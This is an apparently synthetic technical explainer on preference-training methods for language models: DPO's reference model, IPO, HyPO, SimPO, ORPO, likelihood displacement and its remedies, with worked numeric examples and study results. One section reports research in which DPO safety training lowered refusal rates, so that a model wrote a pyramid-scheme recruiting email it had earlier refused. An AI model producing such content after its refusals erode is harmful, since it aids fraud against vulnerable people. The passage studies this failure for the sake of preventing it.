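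*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) targets human effort at the labels an AI probably got wrong. The AI labels every pair, and a reward model trained on those labels produces scores that help to identify the likely errors. People correct some of these, and the process repeats. On Anthropic's dialogue data and Reddit summaries, this matched the results of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work.

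Routing works less well if the AI's mistakes don't look unusual. If a judge always prefers longer answers, a reward model trained on its labels will learn the same preference with high confidence, and neither will flag the pairs where the shorter answer is better. To find such a bias, a developer also needs people to label a random sample of pairs, including ones on which the AI seems certain. Two experts working alone on the safety proposals agreed barely more often than chance, so for material like that, even a random sample may reveal little unless the labellers have time to discuss their choices.

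## What does DPO's reference model do, and when does it mislead?

DPO's reference model is the policy's starting point. The loss depends on how far training has moved the policy from there towards the preferred answer, which lets DPO apply RLHF's KL penalty without reinforcement learning. But if the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, the loss can become small while the policy still favours that answer too. The penalty can also become ineffective when labellers agree, and DPO can reverse some preferences if the policy can't represent them all.

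### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective. For a given prompt, with r(y) as the reward of an answer y, and π and π_ref as its probability under the policy and the reference model, this is the average over the policy's answers of

r(y) − β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The policy that maximises it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, the objective becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

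Suppose the reference model answers the question about the South African president with "Zuma" 80% of the time and "Ramaphosa" 20% of the time, and the rewards are 0.5 and 1.5. With β at 1, the unnormalised values are 0.8 × e^0.5 = 1.32 and 0.2 × e^1.5 = 0.90, so Z is 2.22. The best policy says "Ramaphosa" 40% of the time, twice as often as the reference model. "Zuma" is still the more likely answer, because a larger change would increase the KL penalty by more than it increased the reward. With β at 0.1, the best policy says "Ramaphosa" more than 99.9% of the time.

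Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because the sum runs over every text the model could write. DPO gets round this by taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging it:

r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

The last term depends on the prompt but is the same for every answer to it. In the example, with β = 1, the Ramaphosa answer's reward of 1.5 splits into 0.70 + 0.80, and the Zuma answer's reward of 0.5 splits into −0.30 + 0.80. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the 0.80 cancels and leaves the correct gap of 1.

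What remains is the loss given earlier, with the policy in training standing in for π*. Regrouping its terms makes the reference model's role easier to see:

loss = −log σ(β × (M − M_ref))

M is the policy's margin, log π(preferred) − log π(rejected), and M_ref is the same margin for the reference model. A positive margin means the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

### How much each pair counts

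Training changes the policy so as to raise M. The strength of the push from each pair is β times a weight:

weight = σ(−β × (M − M_ref))

At the start M equals M_ref, so every pair has a weight of 0.5, however right or wrong the reference model was about it. As the policy improves on the reference model for a pair, the weight falls towards 0 and the pair affects training less. If the policy moves the wrong way, the weight rises towards 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

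### Less wrong than the reference

Suppose the reference model's margin on a pair is −5, which makes the rejected answer about 148 times as likely as the preferred one. Training raises the policy's margin to −1. The rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely, but the policy's margin is now 4 higher than the reference model's, so the pair's weight has fallen by an amount that depends on β. The last column of the table shows the weight under HyPO, a modified loss described below.

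| β | Weight at the start | DPO weight at a margin of −1 | HyPO weight at a margin of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. At β = 1 the pair barely influences training by this point, while at the more usual values of 0.1 and 0.01 it keeps most of its weight. But a margin of 5 is small for a long answer. If each of 300 tokens is 10% more likely in one answer than in the other, the margin is about 29. Closing that gap would reduce the weight to about 0.05 at β = 0.1, and to 0.43 at β = 0.01.

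The weight fades because of the KL penalty, not because of an error in DPO's derivation. If the true reward gap is 1 and β is 1, the best policy under the RLHF objective has a margin of −4, so a policy at −1 has already moved past that optimum. The fading weight does harm when the reference model's preference was a mistake that the developer wanted to correct.

Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues measured the margins of three versions of Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI labels. Even the best-trained version gave the rejected answer a higher probability in about 45% of pairs. Length may explain part of this, because the researchers summed log-probabilities over the whole answer, and a longer answer usually has a lower total. The reference model may therefore give the chosen answer a lower probability just because that answer is longer.

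The mismatch also shows up after training. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) looked at training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by its change from the reference model. In almost half of them, the model still gave the rejected answer a higher average probability per token. This is less damaging than it sounds, because a deployed model writes a new answer instead of choosing between the two in a pair, and it may be very unlikely to write either of them.

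Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy, HyPO, which replaces M_ref with zero whenever it is negative. The loss then stays high until the policy itself favours the preferred answer. In a controlled comparison on Llama 3 8B, the policy ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly with HyPO, up from 55.9% with DPO, and an AI judge preferred the HyPO model's answers 55.9% of the time. The run used a β of 0.01, at which DPO's weights fade slowly, so some of the gain may have come from HyPO giving pairs with a negative M_ref more weight from the start.

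HyPO removes a safeguard against bad labels. When the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, the label may be wrong, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method would then reinforce the mistake more strongly. This matters for human data because labellers often disagree.

### When every label agrees

Whether β limits how far the policy moves from the reference model depends on the labels. Suppose five people compare two answers and four of them choose A. The DPO loss over those five labels is lowest when the predicted preference for A is 80%, which requires the policy's log-probability margin for A over the other answer to exceed the reference model's by ln 4 / β. That is 1.39 when β is 1 and 13.9 when β is 0.1, so with these labels a larger β does keep the policy closer to the reference model.

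If all five people choose A, the loss is lowest at a predicted preference of 100%. No finite margin can produce that, so a larger margin always lowers the loss further. The policy that minimises the loss never gives answer B, whatever the value of β. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that small samples make this problem much more common. Even if only 80% of people prefer A, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair in them appears unanimous.

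RLHF uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, so in theory it has the same problem. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model protects it. Unanimous labels imply an infinite score gap, but developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the gap finite, so the KL penalty still limits the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

The objection concerns where DPO training would end if it ran for long enough, and developers usually stop well before that. Yuan and colleagues, for example, trained for one pass through the data at a low learning rate. But a developer who stops early is relying on the length of training to limit the policy's drift from the reference model, and β no longer guarantees that limit.

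#### Aiming for a fixed gap

Azar and colleagues' alternative, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. The reward for an answer becomes its probability of beating another answer drawn from the same source as the data. A probability can't exceed 1, so unanimous labels no longer imply an infinite reward. For a single labelled pair, the loss is

(M − M_ref − 1/(2β))²

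This gives the policy a target. The policy's margin should exceed the reference model's by 5 when β is 0.1, and by 0.5 when β is 1. Going past the target raises the loss again.

If the reference model considers two answers equally likely and everyone prefers the first, fully trained DPO gives the first answer every time, whatever β is. IPO gives it 62% of the time with β at 1 and 99% of the time with β at 0.1, so the developer can use β to choose how far the policy moves from the reference model.

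One drawback of IPO is that it sets the same target for every pair with a single label, whether the choice was obvious or nearly a tie. It also controls only the gap between the two answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that neither IPO nor DPO keeps each answer's own probability close to the reference model's. Both answers could become less likely together, with the lost probability going to answers nobody has labelled. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution, but only if the data can include every answer the reference model might give. If there are three possible answers and the data compares only two of them, infinitely many policies fit equally well.

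Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible answers. When Meng and colleagues trained language models with it, IPO scored below DPO in all four of their main comparisons, by 3 to 7 percentage points. This suggests that runaway margins weren't the main limit on DPO's performance in short training runs, though it doesn't refute the argument about unanimous labels.

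### When the policy can't fit the preferences

The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution. A real model has a limited number of weights, so raising the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can make DPO reverse a preference, even with unlimited labels and perfect training.

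DPO treats the policy's change from the reference model as a reward. If no setting of the weights reproduces the true reward, DPO picks the setting whose predicted preferences best fit the labels. Pairs that appear more often in the data have more influence on this fit.

Their example has three possible answers with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a reference model that gives each a third of the time. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities for the best, middle and worst answers are proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. Raising θ makes the middle answer more likely and the best answer less likely.

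Suppose nearly all the labels compare the middle answer with the worst. Labellers choose the middle answer 73% of the time, because its reward is higher by 1. DPO can match that figure only by raising θ, to 1 if β is also 1:

| Answer | True reward | Probability before | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 33% | 9% |
| Middle | 2 | 33% | 67% |
| Worst | 1 | 33% | 24% |

The average true reward falls from 2 to 1.85. If most labels had compared the best answer with the middle one, DPO would have lowered θ and improved the policy. Buying more labels would help only if they changed the mix of comparisons.

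RLHF with an accurate reward model would also have lowered θ. The KL penalty is zero at the reference model, so any change that improves RLHF's objective must raise the average reward by at least as much as it raises the penalty. But accuracy is a strong assumption here, because a reward model trained on this dataset would have few comparisons involving the best answer and might score it badly.

The example has one adjustable weight and a language model has billions, so the example proves that reversals are possible but doesn't show how often they happen. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, offers some indirect evidence. It adds an adjustable number for every answer in the data, to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. It also penalizes absorbing any part that RLHF would have used to change the policy.

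The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model got 25.4% right, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, including history, where it fell from 38% to 33%. AuxDPO's large improvement doesn't establish that the policy's limits caused DPO's poor result, because AuxDPO's extra numbers might also absorb the effects of mislabelled pairs. The researchers also didn't train a model with RLHF for comparison.

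### Changing the reference model

The simplest remedy is to start with a reference model that suits the data. Public comparisons often contain answers from another model, which the developer may not have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred answers, then use it as both the reference model and the starting policy. This raises the reference model's probability for the preferred answers, so it should give the rejected answer a much higher probability in fewer pairs. However, it adds a round of imitation, which can itself reduce a model's capabilities and variety.

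A developer can also use a reference model that has already had preference training. Yuan and colleagues used one in the full version of HyPO, and their scores fell by about 4 points on average when they removed it. However, the developer has to train that reference model first, and the loss then measures drift from a model that preference training has already changed.

Trust-Region DPO (TR-DPO) updates the reference model during training so that it follows the policy. If the reference model in the earlier example moved from −5 to −1 along with the policy, the pair's weight would return to 0.5 and training would keep correcting the mistake. But there is no longer a firm limit on how far the policy can move from the original model. The slowly updated reference model that Xu and colleagues used with PPO has the same advantage and drawback.

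#### Removing it

SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues introduced, drops the reference model altogether:

loss = −log σ(β × a(preferred) − β × a(rejected) − γ)

Here a is the average log-probability per token of an answer under the policy, and γ is a target margin that the developer sets. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens and a total log-probability of −200, while the rejected answer has 100 tokens and a total of −90. The preferred answer's total is far lower, mostly because the answer is longer. The averages, −1.0 and −0.9, are close. With β at 2 and γ at 1, typical settings for SimPO, the predicted probability that the preferred answer wins is 23%. It reaches 50% only when the preferred answer's average is 0.5 higher than the rejected answer's, which means a probability about 65% higher per token.

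The table gives results from Meng and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues. Each figure is a length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo also serving as the judge. The "base" models had SFT on public data before preference training, and the "Instruct" models had their developers' own training.

| Study | Method | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
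|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng | Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| Meng | DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| Meng | IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| Meng | ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| Meng | SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |
| Yuan | DPO | 22.6% | 35.1% | 24.3% | 40.9% |
| Yuan | TR-DPO | 24.9% | 36.5% | 31.8% | 46.7% |
| Yuan | SimPO | 27.3% | 38.4% | 30.7% | 46.0% |
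| Yuan | HyPO (full version) | 32.8% | 38.9% | 34.7% | 49.5% |

SimPO beat DPO in every setting in both studies. But DPO's score on the Mistral base model was 7.5 points higher in the second study than in the first, a larger gap than the one between DPO and SimPO in either study. A new method's lead over DPO can therefore depend a good deal on how well the researchers ran DPO. HyPO's gain over DPO also comes only partly from its change to the loss, which on its own raised the Llama base model's score from 24.3% to 28.8%. The remaining 6 points came from the better reference model and an added target margin.

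SimPO's lead depends on its target margin and its averaging over tokens, not just on removing the reference model. On the Mistral base model, SimPO scored 16.8% without the target margin, not far above DPO's 15.1%. Without the averaging, it scored 11.9% and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. DPO's reference model partly corrects for length, because a long answer has a low total probability under both models and comparing them cancels much of the effect. A method that drops the reference model therefore has to correct for length in another way.

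SimPO cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard implementation of DPO. Meng and colleagues note that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if developers ran the reference model separately from training. Since the reference model never changes in standard DPO, a developer can compute its probabilities once and store them.

#### What removing it gives up

Without a reference model, nothing in the loss penalises drift from the original model. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's models stayed fairly close to it anyway, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates. Yuan and colleagues ran six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. SimPO's average was 0.5 to 1.9 points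 below DPO's in three of the four settings and slightly above it in the other, so its disadvantage is small and may not be real.

The risk is greater when the policy learns from its own new answers. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) shows that the core of SimPO's loss follows from an RLHF objective that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, or unpredictability. SimPO's averaging over tokens and its target margin are practical additions to that core. Çağatan and Akgün then used this objective in reinforcement learning to train Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with a learned reward model scoring the summaries.

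The models trained with the entropy bonus quickly over-optimised at a learning rate that works well with a KL penalty. A lower rate stabilised the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. But the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised even at lower rates and never beat the SFT model, although it trained well at the higher rate with a KL penalty. Removing the entropy bonus made little difference in the smallest model's stable runs, so the bonus didn't explain their stability. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, so the odd result for the 2.8-billion-parameter model could be chance. They attribute SimPO's better record to its fixed dataset and target margin, which limit the policy in ways that reinforcement learning doesn't. Adapting SimPO to train on fresh answers would remove the limit that the fixed dataset provides.

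Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) replaces the reference model with imitation. Its loss is

−log p(preferred) − λ log σ(log odds(preferred) − log odds(rejected))

where p is an answer's typical probability per token (the exponential of SimPO's average), the odds are p/(1 − p), and λ sets the strength of the comparison. The first term is ordinary SFT on the preferred answer, so a developer can combine SFT and preference training in one stage. It also pushes directly against a fall in the preferred answer's probability, which DPO's loss permits. In exchange, ORPO ties the policy to the quality of the stored answers. The better of two poor answers is still a poor example to imitate. Meng and colleagues gave ORPO the same SFT starting point as the other methods, which helped it, but it still scored below DPO in all four settings. The gap was less than half a point on the Mistral base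 model and nearly 12 points on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

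## Why can DPO make the preferred answer less likely?

The DPO loss depends only on how much training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Training can widen the gap by making the preferred answer more likely or the rejected answer less likely. It can also make both less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls further. The loss then decreases even though the preferred answer loses probability to answers that nobody compared. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They found that it can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests after training meant to make it refuse more.

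Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 0.40 each. The table shows two possible results of training with β at 0.1:

| | Before | Both answers fall | Preferred answer rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.727 |
| Rejected answer | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.073 |
| Everything else | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

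In both cases the preferred answer ends up ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the gap has grown by ln 10, or 2.30. Multiplying by β gives 0.23, so the loss is −log σ(0.23), or 0.585, in both cases. In the first case, though, the model gives the preferred answer half as often as before, and 78% of its answers are ones no labeller judged.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a real example from GPT-2 Medium, trained on 100 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. The preferred answers' average log-probability fell from −247 to −308, and the rejected answers' fell from −259 to −437. The model was trained for 1,000 passes through the data, far more than a developer would normally use, but more than half of the drop for preferred answers came in the first 100. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that both answers' probabilities can also fall in Pythia-410M, and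 *ACPO* (2026) found the same in models that take images as well as text.

### When displacement does harm

A model will hardly ever write a particular long answer word for word, so it may not matter if that answer becomes less likely. The effect depends on what the model writes instead. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the preferred one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They think it is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record. In mathematics few answers are correct, so almost any displacement does harm. This may be why several studies found that DPO lowered scores on maths and reasoning.

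Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, give one reason why answers can improve while their probabilities fall. They found that most of the fall comes from a few tokens. In Mistral 7B, their figures imply that about 5% of tokens accounted for two thirds of it. Many of these tokens were full stops, line breaks and common words such as "the". A long answer can therefore lose most of its probability even though the model still writes much the same thing.

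### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues first studied displacement in the simplest setting they could. They asked small models whether they would make a given statement, such as one about the ends justifying the means. They trained each model with SFT to answer in one word, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over up to ten runs.

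| Model | Preferred and rejected words | Fall in the preferred word | Some words that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "no", "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |
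| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No" |

The falls ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. Much of the lost probability went to the same word in lower case or with a space in front, which is harmless. But when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings, a word with the opposite meaning could become more likely. In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" in all eight stable runs, by an average of 0.40 within five steps. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to variants of "no". In the other two models, opposite words were among those that gained the most probability in only a few runs.

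The experiment rules out several explanations that other researchers had proposed. Displacement occurred with one prompt and one-word answers, so it can't depend on long answers or on many training examples competing for a model's limited capacity. It also occurred without the SFT stage, and with IPO in place of DPO.

### Why similar answers cause it

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. It also has a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. To score a token as the next one, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and a higher score means a higher probability. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of

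list for "No" − list for "Never"

Anything the two words have in common cancels out. Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, −0.5). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1), which reduces emphasis and does nothing for negation. Moving the hidden embedding by twice this amount leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 1:

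| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 80% | 66% |
| "Never" | 5% | 0.6% |
| "Yes" | 15% | 34% |

The loss improves because "No" is now 118 times as likely as "Never", up from 16 times. But "No" itself has become less likely, and "Yes" has become more than twice as likely.

Real training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, which pushes the probability of "No" back up, so the result depends on which effect is stronger. Razin and colleagues compared the lists for every pair of words in their experiment and found that the difference between the two lists always pointed more at right angles to the preferred word's list than along it. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part at right angles was about 20 times as long as the part along the list. Their theory describes only the direction of change at each moment, and it treats hidden embeddings as numbers that training can adjust directly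 rather than as outputs of a network.

### What the CHES score computes

In longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Razin and colleagues add up those for the preferred answer to get A, and those for the rejected answer to get B. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = A · B − A · A

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. If A is (3, 1), a similar rejected answer with B at (3, 0) scores 9 − 10 = −1. A very different one with B at (0, 2) scores 2 − 10 = −8. A higher score predicts more displacement. The developer can calculate it by running each pair through the starting model once, without any training.

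To test the score, the researchers sorted pairs from UltraFeedback into five sets of 512, from lowest-scoring to highest-scoring, and trained three models separately on each set. In all three models, the change in the preferred answers' probability followed the order of the scores exactly. The highest-scoring pairs caused severe displacement, while the lowest-scoring pairs made the preferred answers more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict displacement.

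The score also depends on length. A longer rejected answer adds more terms to B, which usually raises the score. Razin and colleagues therefore divided by the answers' lengths when they used the score to choose training data, so that they wouldn't simply select pairs with long preferred answers.

### Training a model to refuse

The most worrying result came from a realistic attempt at safety training. Razin and colleagues had a model write two answers to each of about 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. An AI judge marked each answer as a refusal or not, and the researchers preferred refusals to other answers. If both answers were of the same type, a small reward model chose between them. They then trained the model with DPO for one pass over 85% of the prompts.

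Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the training prompts before DPO and 33.4% afterwards. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on held-out test prompts. All the training was meant to increase refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. In one pair, Llama declined twice, in nearly the same words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. After training to prefer one refusal to the other, it wrote the email. As with "No" and "Never", this happened because the difference between two refusals has little to do with refusing. Training only on pairs with two harmful answers caused the same problem.

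The researchers used the highest of five learning rates at which the loss still improved, so a developer who used a lower rate might see less damage. They also don't claim that DPO usually has this effect.

### Removing pairs or adding imitation

One remedy is to add an imitation term to the loss:

DPO loss − λ × log π(preferred)

This term, like the similar one in ORPO, counteracts any fall in the preferred answer's probability, and λ sets its strength. Razin and colleagues compared it with filtering, which meant training with the normal DPO loss on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Both methods prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

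The two remedies affect the preferred answers' log-probabilities differently. In Llama, these fell by 48 on average with plain DPO and rose by 29 with the imitation term. With filtering they still fell by 28, even though the model refused more often. The probability must have moved largely to other refusals, so this displacement was harmless. The imitation term makes the particular refusal in the dataset more likely, but training still includes the pairs that push the model away from refusing in general. Filtering probably worked better because it removes most of those pairs and keeps ones that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer.

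Keeping 5% left only about 18 pairs, and keeping up to 15% gave similar results. Above 15%, refusals fell again. The researchers didn't test a random 5%, so some of the benefit may have come from training on less data, as it did in Kim and colleagues' work on the alignment tax.

An imitation term can also be too strong. When Im and colleagues added one to DPO and trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, the model ranked only 38% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a loss with an imitation term largely prevented preferred answers from becoming less likely. It didn't test the loss without the term, so the answers might not have become less likely even without it.

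### Replacing the KL divergence

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces displacement partly to the KL penalty. Let t be an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of t log t over the reference model's answers. Since t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, the penalty on an answer is smallest when its probability is about 63% lower under the policy than under the reference model.

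This does no harm when the penalty covers all possible answers, because the lost probability moves to other answers and raises the penalty there. But Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises only the labelled answers. Under that objective, if some unlabelled answer has at least as high a reward, the best policy gives every labelled answer no more than 37% of its original probability. They prove that preventing this requires a penalty that is lowest at t = 1 or above, but not that such a penalty is enough.

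Their loss, SquaredPO, uses a penalty of (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. In effect, it divides β by t for each answer, so β doubles for an answer whose probability has halved. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with the original model's.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
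|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

After the first pass, DPO did increasing damage and SquaredPO did none. Preferred answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred answers that lost probability during the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

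However, a win rate of 51% means that the model's summaries were hardly better than before training. SquaredPO may be stable partly because it stops changing the policy so soon. At the β of 0.01 used here, a pair has almost no further effect once the rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by 6, if the preferred answer's hasn't changed. DPO would still give that pair nearly its full starting weight. Pipano and colleagues used settings chosen for DPO, so SquaredPO might do better with its own. Developers also often train for only one pass, and the two methods performed about equally well here after one pass.

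### Preserving the pair's total probability

Im and colleagues' remedy, N-DPO, adds a penalty when the two answers' combined probability changes:

λ × (log [(p(preferred) + p(rejected)) / (p_ref(preferred) + p_ref(rejected))])²

Here p is an answer's typical probability per token. If we treat each answer in the example at the start of this section as a single token, the combined probability drops from 0.80 to 0.22 when both answers become less likely, which adds a penalty of 1.67λ to the loss. When the preferred answer's probability rises to 0.727, the combined probability stays at 0.80 and the penalty is zero, so the two outcomes no longer have the same loss.

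They tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each trained for one pass on UltraFeedback, which is a wider test than Pipano and colleagues gave SquaredPO. The table shows length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on 805 instructions and, in brackets, the average change on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. DPOP is an earlier loss that is also designed to keep the preferred answer's probability from falling.

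| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% (−2.8) | 21.7% (−3.3) | 9.0% (−1.6) |
| DPO with imitation term | 20.1% (+3.9) | 4.1% (+0.5) | 2.7% (−4.9) |
| DPOP | 18.2% (+0.8) | 15.9% (+1.4) | 4.4% (+1.3) |
| N-DPO | 25.5% (−1.0) | 25.0% (+3.0) | 9.9% (+0.7) |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for every model, but it also averages probabilities over tokens, which standard DPO doesn't. When Im and colleagues kept the averaging and removed only the penalty, the win rate fell by 0.7 to 1.9 points, so the penalty itself seems to help only modestly. The 4.1% for Llama with the imitation term may be due to poorly chosen settings, because the paper reports two very different scores for this method on an easier test, 76% and 94%.

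It's also unclear how reliably the penalty prevents displacement. In Llama, the preferred answers kept more of their probability with N-DPO than with DPO. In Mistral and OLMo, the average fall per token was larger with N-DPO, perhaps because its learning rate was about three times as high. Adding the same penalty to SimPO raised OLMo's win rate from 5.2% to 8.7% but lowered its benchmark average by another 4 points.

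Other evidence gives reason to be cautious about new losses. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) proposes a correction that raised a DPO-trained Mistral model's average benchmark score from 24.3% to 36.4%. But this only brought it level with SimPO, which gained nothing from the correction, so the correction may mainly have made up for a bad DPO run. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, five times each. None was significantly better than the original DPO after adjustment for the number of comparisons. The best was ORPO, with a lead of 4 points. However, a small improvement could easily go undetected with five runs per method.

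### Ranking well while writing nonsense

Displacement can continue until a model no longer writes sensible text. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 2 7B to rank four answers to questions about driving. The model picked the best answer in 99.5% of new lists, but nearly everything it wrote was the meaningless token "textt", repeated. With the same loss, 14 of 17 pretrained models collapsed in a similar way, some only after several times as much training.

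The cause was a shift in the hidden embeddings that affected both good and bad answers. It lowered the log-probabilities of both by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3, so the loss barely penalized it. Adding the same shift to an untrained copy of the model made it collapse too. An imitation term didn't prevent the collapse.

The loss was similar to SimPO's but had no target margin. A model trained with standard DPO showed a similar shift but still wrote normally, even after three times the usual training. The danger is therefore greater with losses that keep driving the model toward a large gap per token. In 17 runs on UltraFeedback, Li and colleagues also found that the better a model ranked held-out pairs, the less often two reward models scored its answers above the original model's. Developers should therefore read or score newly generated answers, because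 ranking accuracy can improve while the answers get worse.

### Which pairs are worth labelling?

With DPO, a label on two nearly identical answers can be worse than no label. In Razin and colleagues' refusal data, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and training was safe only when it used 5% to 15% of the pairs. An AI labeled these pairs. If people had labeled them at $1 each, each label worth keeping would have cost about $7 to $20. Close pairs also tend to get the least reliable labels, as Lin and colleagues found with AI judges.

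A developer could avoid much of this waste by filtering pairs before buying labels. The CHES score depends on which answer is preferred, but the developer can calculate it both ways and skip pairs that score high either way. Nobody seems to have tested this. Razin and colleagues tried filtering only on refusals, so they don't know whether it would improve a general assistant. Checking for similar embeddings is also different from checking for similar probabilities, as Kim and colleagues did, because two equally likely answers can have very different meanings.

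The developer can also create pairs whose answers differ more. Razin and colleagues paired refusals with harmful answers, using human-labelled answers from a range of other models. The preferred answers became more likely and refusals didn't fall. The lower learning rate they used for this data may have helped. But answers the model didn't write itself can cause other problems, such as the Index model's excessive refusals. It may be safer to have the model write both a clear refusal and a clearly harmful answer, so that the pair differs mainly in whether the model refuses.

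## Does training on fixed comparisons match reinforcement learning?

On general chat data, DPO comes within about one point of PPO when both learn from the same labels. The gap is much larger when the stored answers are unlike the model's own. In one programming experiment, a model trained with DPO solved none of the problems. Sampling new answers during training closes part of the gap, but a person or another model then has to judge them.

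### Answers the loss never sees

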